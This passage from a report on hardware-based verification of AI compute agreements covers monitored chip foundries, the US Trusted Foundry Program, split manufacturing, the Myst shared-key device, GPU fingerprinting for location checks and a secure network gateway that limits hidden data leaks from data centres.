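Aarne and Petrie propose that an international body, the member states or both monitor the manufacture of the guarantee processor. The first two columns of the table describe their main measures. The third column gives a judgement about which secrets a foundry or designer might lose.

| Measure | Dishonesty it could expose | Secrets it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
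| Production machines locked to the agreed design | A foundry that prints a different circuit | The foundry's machines and settings |
| Tests of every chip by a party other than the manufacturer | A foundry that ships altered chips | The share of chips that work |
| Random assignment of chips to test sites | A tester who cooperates with the foundry | Very little |
| Cameras and resident staff from each bloc | Unrecorded batches and unauthorised visitors | Production methods and other customers' orders |
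| Detailed imaging of a random sample | Circuits that differ from the design | The layout and the foundry's building blocks |
| Random samples for outside researchers | Flaws that official testers missed or ignored | Little, if the design is already public |

Assigning chips to test sites at random takes little effort and makes collusion much harder. Suppose that attackers have altered 20 chips and control one of four test sites. If they can choose where the chips go, they will send all 20 to their own site. If each chip goes to a random site, the chance that all 20 arrive there is 0.25<sup>20</sup>, or less than one in a trillion. However, random assignment makes no difference if all four sites run the same test and the altered chips pass it.

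Under the plan, devices that fail testing would go to a trusted facility for destruction. This would prevent a packager from reporting working chips as scrap, which was possible under earlier proposals. Each customer would receive a random selection of devices, so an attacker could not reliably buy an altered batch. Intelligence agencies and other groups would have permission to try to defeat the oversight and would earn rewards for succeeding.

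These measures would reduce reliance on any one factory or tester, but the observers could leak secrets or ignore violations. Harack and colleagues call the general problem the transparency-security tradeoff, because openness that proves compliance may make a state less secure. Foundries and chip designers face a commercial version of this tradeoff, since their methods and layouts are among their most valuable property.

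Inspecting a leading-edge factory raises commercial and security problems at once. The American export controls introduced in October 2022 cover expertise in making chips smaller than 14nm as well as the chips themselves (Blessing, 2025, *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025*). A Chinese inspector stationed beside TSMC's 3nm production line might learn the expertise those controls are meant to withhold. TSMC's other customers would probably object too.

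The problem is much smaller if observers watch only a plant that makes guarantee processors. These simple chips probably do not need the newest manufacturing process, so the plant would have fewer secrets to protect. Harack and colleagues also favour narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres, and a jointly verified data centre for confidential checks. They think such a scheme could verify rules on AI development within a few years if governments made a serious effort. No rival governments are known to have run a chip factory under joint oversight, so this approach remains untested in practice.

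### The record of trusted foundries

The United States has much longer experience with a less ambitious arrangement, in which one government vets its own suppliers. The Defense Department and the NSA set up the Trusted Foundry Program in 2004, and IBM became the only provider of secure foundry services under a ten-year contract. By 2007 the programme also covered firms that design, assemble, test and package chips. The government assesses the people and processes at each firm, and staff and buildings need security clearances.

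By August 2014 the programme had 64 accredited suppliers, but GAO's *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (2015) found that only IBM offered the leading-edge technology the military needed. Accreditation did not guarantee orders, and military demand was too small to influence the industry. When IBM transferred its factories to GlobalFoundries in 2015, the department had no ready alternative. GlobalFoundries was based in the United States, but its main investor was an arm of the United Arab Emirates government, so the sale needed approval from the US committee that reviews foreign investment.

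In 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped pursuing processes below 12nm, so the programme could no longer guarantee the most advanced chips, as Blessing describes. The government kept the arrangement for older chips, and in 2023 awarded GlobalFoundries a third consecutive ten-year contract, worth $3.1 billion according to I-Connect007's *U.S. Government Awards GlobalFoundries New $3.1 Billion, 10-Year Contract*. For advanced chips, the government awarded Intel $3 billion in 2024 for a programme called Secure Enclave.

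The trusted-foundry programme shows that a government can maintain vetted production for two decades, but also that vetting can leave it dependent on one company's business decisions. The programme is weak evidence on whether vetting prevents tampering, because nobody has publicly confirmed a Trojan in a chip from either an accredited or an ordinary foundry.

American policy now relies less on accreditation alone. A 2025 Defense Department instruction requires evidence-based assurance, partly for cases where no trusted supplier is available. The NSA's August 2026 guidance on custom chips sorts threats into 18 categories, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*. Rambus reports that programmes must still use accredited suppliers unless they request a waiver, and should run extra checks on any work done elsewhere.

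The NSA's guidance mainly covers single-chip packages and excludes firmware and software. A Rubin GPU shares its package with eight stacks of memory and depends on signed firmware, so the NSA's first level of assurance would leave out much of what a Verifier needs to check.

China would have little reason to accept a factory just because the Pentagon had cleared its staff. Even for an American Verifier, the 12nm limit would rule out GlobalFoundries for a leading GPU, though probably not for a guarantee processor.

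### Splitting a chip between two foundries

Split manufacturing divides a chip's production between an advanced foundry that the customer distrusts and an older one that it trusts. The advanced foundry makes the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring, and the trusted foundry adds the upper wiring, which needs less advanced equipment. The advanced foundry never receives the complete design, so it should have difficulty working out where to place a useful Trojan.

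The US intelligence research agency IARPA promoted the idea, but the idea's security record is mixed. A 2013 conference paper quoted by SemiWiki reported an attack in which the first foundry recovered 96 per cent of the missing connections. The same researchers proposed a defence that misleads the foundry into guessing the connections wrongly. SemiWiki also lists practical difficulties, such as aligning the layers made in two factories and ensuring that their materials are compatible.

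*Protect Your Chip Design Intellectual Property* (2019) compares split manufacturing with two other ways to protect a design, and says that chipmakers have selectively built such protections into real chips. In its usual form, split manufacturing protects against the first foundry but not against the second foundry or the test facility. A dishonest designer could also put a backdoor in the design before it is split.

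Garg's *Inspiring Trust in Outsourced Integrated Circuit Fabrication* discusses a related approach that pairs a chip from an untrusted foundry with one from a trusted, less advanced foundry. This is closer to flexHEG because the trusted part is a separate chip. No factory has to continue work on a wafer that another company started, and the trusted foundry does not have to make a chip that performs as well as the main one.

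### Sharing a key among chips from different makers

*A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues, 2017) describes Myst, a device built to protect cryptographic keys without a trusted foundry. Its design assumes that some of its chips are compromised. The prototype has 120 smart-card chips on one board, divided into groups. The chips in each group should come from manufacturers with separate supply chains, so that one attacker cannot easily corrupt them all.

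No chip ever holds the whole key. The members of a group create it together:

1. Each chip *i* chooses a random secret, *x*<sub>*i*</sub>, and calculates a public value, *Y*<sub>*i*</sub> = *x*<sub>*i*</sub> × *G*. Here *G* is a fixed point on an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure in which working backwards from *Y*<sub>*i*</sub> to *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is impractical.
2. Each chip sends the others a hash of *Y*<sub>*i*</sub>. This commits it to a value before it sees theirs.
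3. The chips reveal their public values and check them against the hashes.
4. They add the values to get the group's public key, *Y* = *Y*<sub>1</sub> + … + *Y*<sub>*k*</sub>. The matching secret key is the sum of all the *x*<sub>*i*</sub>, which nobody calculates.

To sign or decrypt something, each chip uses its own share of the key, and the system combines the results. If every chip must take part, an attacker who controls all but one still cannot obtain the key, so the guarantee fails only if all the suppliers are dishonest together. If each of the *k* chips has an independent probability *p* of being compromised, the key is safe with probability 1 − *p*<sup>*k*</sup>.

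However, any one chip can block the whole group by failing to take part. The operator can tolerate such failures by requiring only *k* of the group's *t* chips, but then fewer malicious chips are needed to compromise the key.

| Group | Leaking chips it can tolerate (*k* − 1) | Refusing chips it can tolerate (*t* − *k*) |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary chip | 0 | 0 |
| All of three chips | 2 | 0 |
| Any three of five chips | 2 | 2 |

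Mavroudis and colleagues required every chip in a group to take part, because they considered a chip that refuses to work easier to detect and replace than one that secretly leaks. Decryption took 119 milliseconds and signing about 517 milliseconds, and adding chips to a group increased these times by less than 1 per cent. Creating a key, however, took about 90 milliseconds longer for each additional chip. With 40 groups of three chips, the board handled 315 decryptions or 77 signatures a second.

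Myst, the design by Mavroudis and colleagues, still relies on software without backdoors and on an honest operator to choose varied chips and set them up correctly. Using different foundries is not enough if all the chips have the same designer, because a designer's backdoor would be in every chip. Myst then protects only against changes made during manufacturing.

An AI accelerator cannot easily use the same method for its main work. Signing divides into small calculations on separate shares, but training a model requires an enormous number of calculations on the same data. In Shavit's example, an H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second. Neural networks can run on secrets divided among chips, but far more slowly, because the chips must keep exchanging information. Repeating all the work on chips from three makers would need about three times the hardware and would expose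 the data to all three.

Suitable chips would also be hard to find. Several smart-card makers own foundries, whereas most leading AI chips depend on TSMC, whatever their brand.

Myst could be more useful for protecting keys held outside the AI chip. A group of Myst chips could hold a regulator's licence key, an attestation service's certificate key or a vendor's firmware key, so that one corrupt supplier could not copy it. The AI chip's own report could still be false, because a GPU with altered circuits could supply false information for an uncompromised group to sign.

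### Identifying a GPU without a stored key

Another approach replaces the stored key with the tiny differences that manufacturing leaves between chips of the same model. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) uses these differences to tell GPUs apart. Its program makes different parts of a GPU race to update a shared counter. The order in which the parts succeed varies from chip to chip and serves as a fingerprint.

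1. Before sale, a registrar runs the program on each GPU with many random starting values, called seeds, and records the fingerprints.
2. After sale, a server sends the GPU a seed that it has not used before.
3. The GPU runs the program and returns the fingerprint.
4. The server compares the reply with its records and uses the response time to limit the GPU's distance.

Using a new seed each time prevents the owner from replaying an old answer after moving the GPU. Tee and Happel ran each of two seeds ten times on each of 24 Nvidia H200s rented from a cloud provider, for 480 runs in all. They used eight of every ten runs as the register and the other two as checks.

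| Check | GPUs identified correctly | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 98.8% | 97.3% to 99.5% |
| Better match of two runs | 100% | 98.5% to 100% |

The results are encouraging, but identifying one GPU among 24 is much easier than identifying one among millions. Tee and Happel expect that a larger register would need more measurements of each chip. They still have to test whether fingerprints stay the same after transport, restarts, temperature changes and years of use.

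Timing is a more immediate problem because each run takes about 2.9 seconds, far longer than the signal's journey. If the running time were uncertain by only 1 per cent, or 29 milliseconds, a signal in optical fibre could travel 2,900 km and back in that time. An owner who made the program run faster by the same amount could use the time saved to move the chip. Tee and Happel acknowledge that the program must run consistently and that nobody should be able to speed it up or simulate the chip quickly enough to answer in its place.

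Registering one GPU for five years of daily checks would take nearly 12 hours, because it needs about 1,830 seeds with eight recorded runs each.

With fingerprinting, the Verifier would have to trust the registrar instead of whoever installs the secret key, and stealing that key would no longer help an owner pass the check. If the registrar leaked the recorded answers, another machine could use them to impersonate the GPU, much as it could with a copied key. A fingerprint also cannot show that a GPU is free of Trojans, since a GPU with one would have a fingerprint too.

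*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes another way to identify a GPU and its network location without a vendor key or special hardware. The method is meant for customers who rent a consumer Blackwell card, which lacks the attestation features of data-centre models. According to the paper, an adversary can evade location estimates based on network delays. Removing the vendor's key therefore does not by itself make the location reliable.

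### Recording traffic outside the AI chips

Cankaya and colleagues build their network taps into a Secure Gateway Device between a data centre and the outside world. The Prover keeps the original traffic so a secure facility can later check a sample of it against the recorded hashes. If the Prover has misreported 0.1 per cent of the records, a random sample of 3,200 has a 96 per cent chance of including at least one false record.

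The Prover wants the device to keep its data secret, and the Verifier wants it to block hidden messages. Each side therefore supplies and trusts its own processors inside the device and can observe what the other side's processors do.

1. Traffic enters the device, which replaces parts of the network labels that could carry a hidden message. It also holds the data briefly and releases it on a fixed schedule, so that the timing carries as little information as possible.
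2. The replacement values must be random, so each side commits to a secret number before either reveals one. If the numbers are *a* and *b*, the device uses *r* = *a* ⊕ *b*, which combines them bit by bit. The result is unpredictable if either side chose its number randomly.
3. A processor that the Verifier trusts calculates the hashes and sends them out through an optical fibre.
4. A passive splitter, a piece of glass that divides the light, gives the Prover an identical copy. The Prover can confirm that only correct hashes have left the building, without being able to interfere with the Verifier's copy.

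Neither side has to trust the other's chip suppliers for this recording step, and the AI chips could come from any manufacturer. But the secure facility that later examines the original data would need hardware that both sides trusted, or similar controls on the information going in and out.

The design depends on physical monitoring of the whole data centre. Every wire to the outside must pass through the device, and nobody may hide a radio or another means of communication in the building. Cankaya and colleagues also mention signals sent through power lines or heat, but they assume that inspectors will deal with these and do not explain how. The design replaces some trust in chip suppliers with trust in inspectors, who would need continuing access to a site that the Prover controls.

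Some information could still leave through the permitted traffic. AI models can give slightly different answers to the same request, and a dishonest Prover could use that variation to hide about 0.1 bits in each token, a word or part of a word. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens per GPU each second could leak:

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, sending a stolen one-terabyte model would take about 2.3 days. Cankaya and colleagues consider this by far the largest remaining leak. They suggest making the models' calculations exactly repeatable, so that an auditor would notice any variation. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published software intended to do this for a large commercial model, which suggests the remedy is practical.

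The gateway had not been physically built when they described it. A simulation handled about 39 million bits per second, roughly 2,500 times slower than one typical 100-gigabit data-centre link. However, existing network equipment already performs some of the gateway's tasks at full speed. They estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

The gateway is meant to prevent the results of a forbidden training run from leaving unnoticed, so even if it worked perfectly, a Prover could still train a model secretly and keep it inside the building. The design also does not limit hidden messages coming in. Cankaya and colleagues recommend additional recorders on the links between the AI chips to capture some of the calculations. The scheme does not cover data centres that the Prover never declared, which a Verifier would have to find through chip registers,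 inspections or intelligence work.
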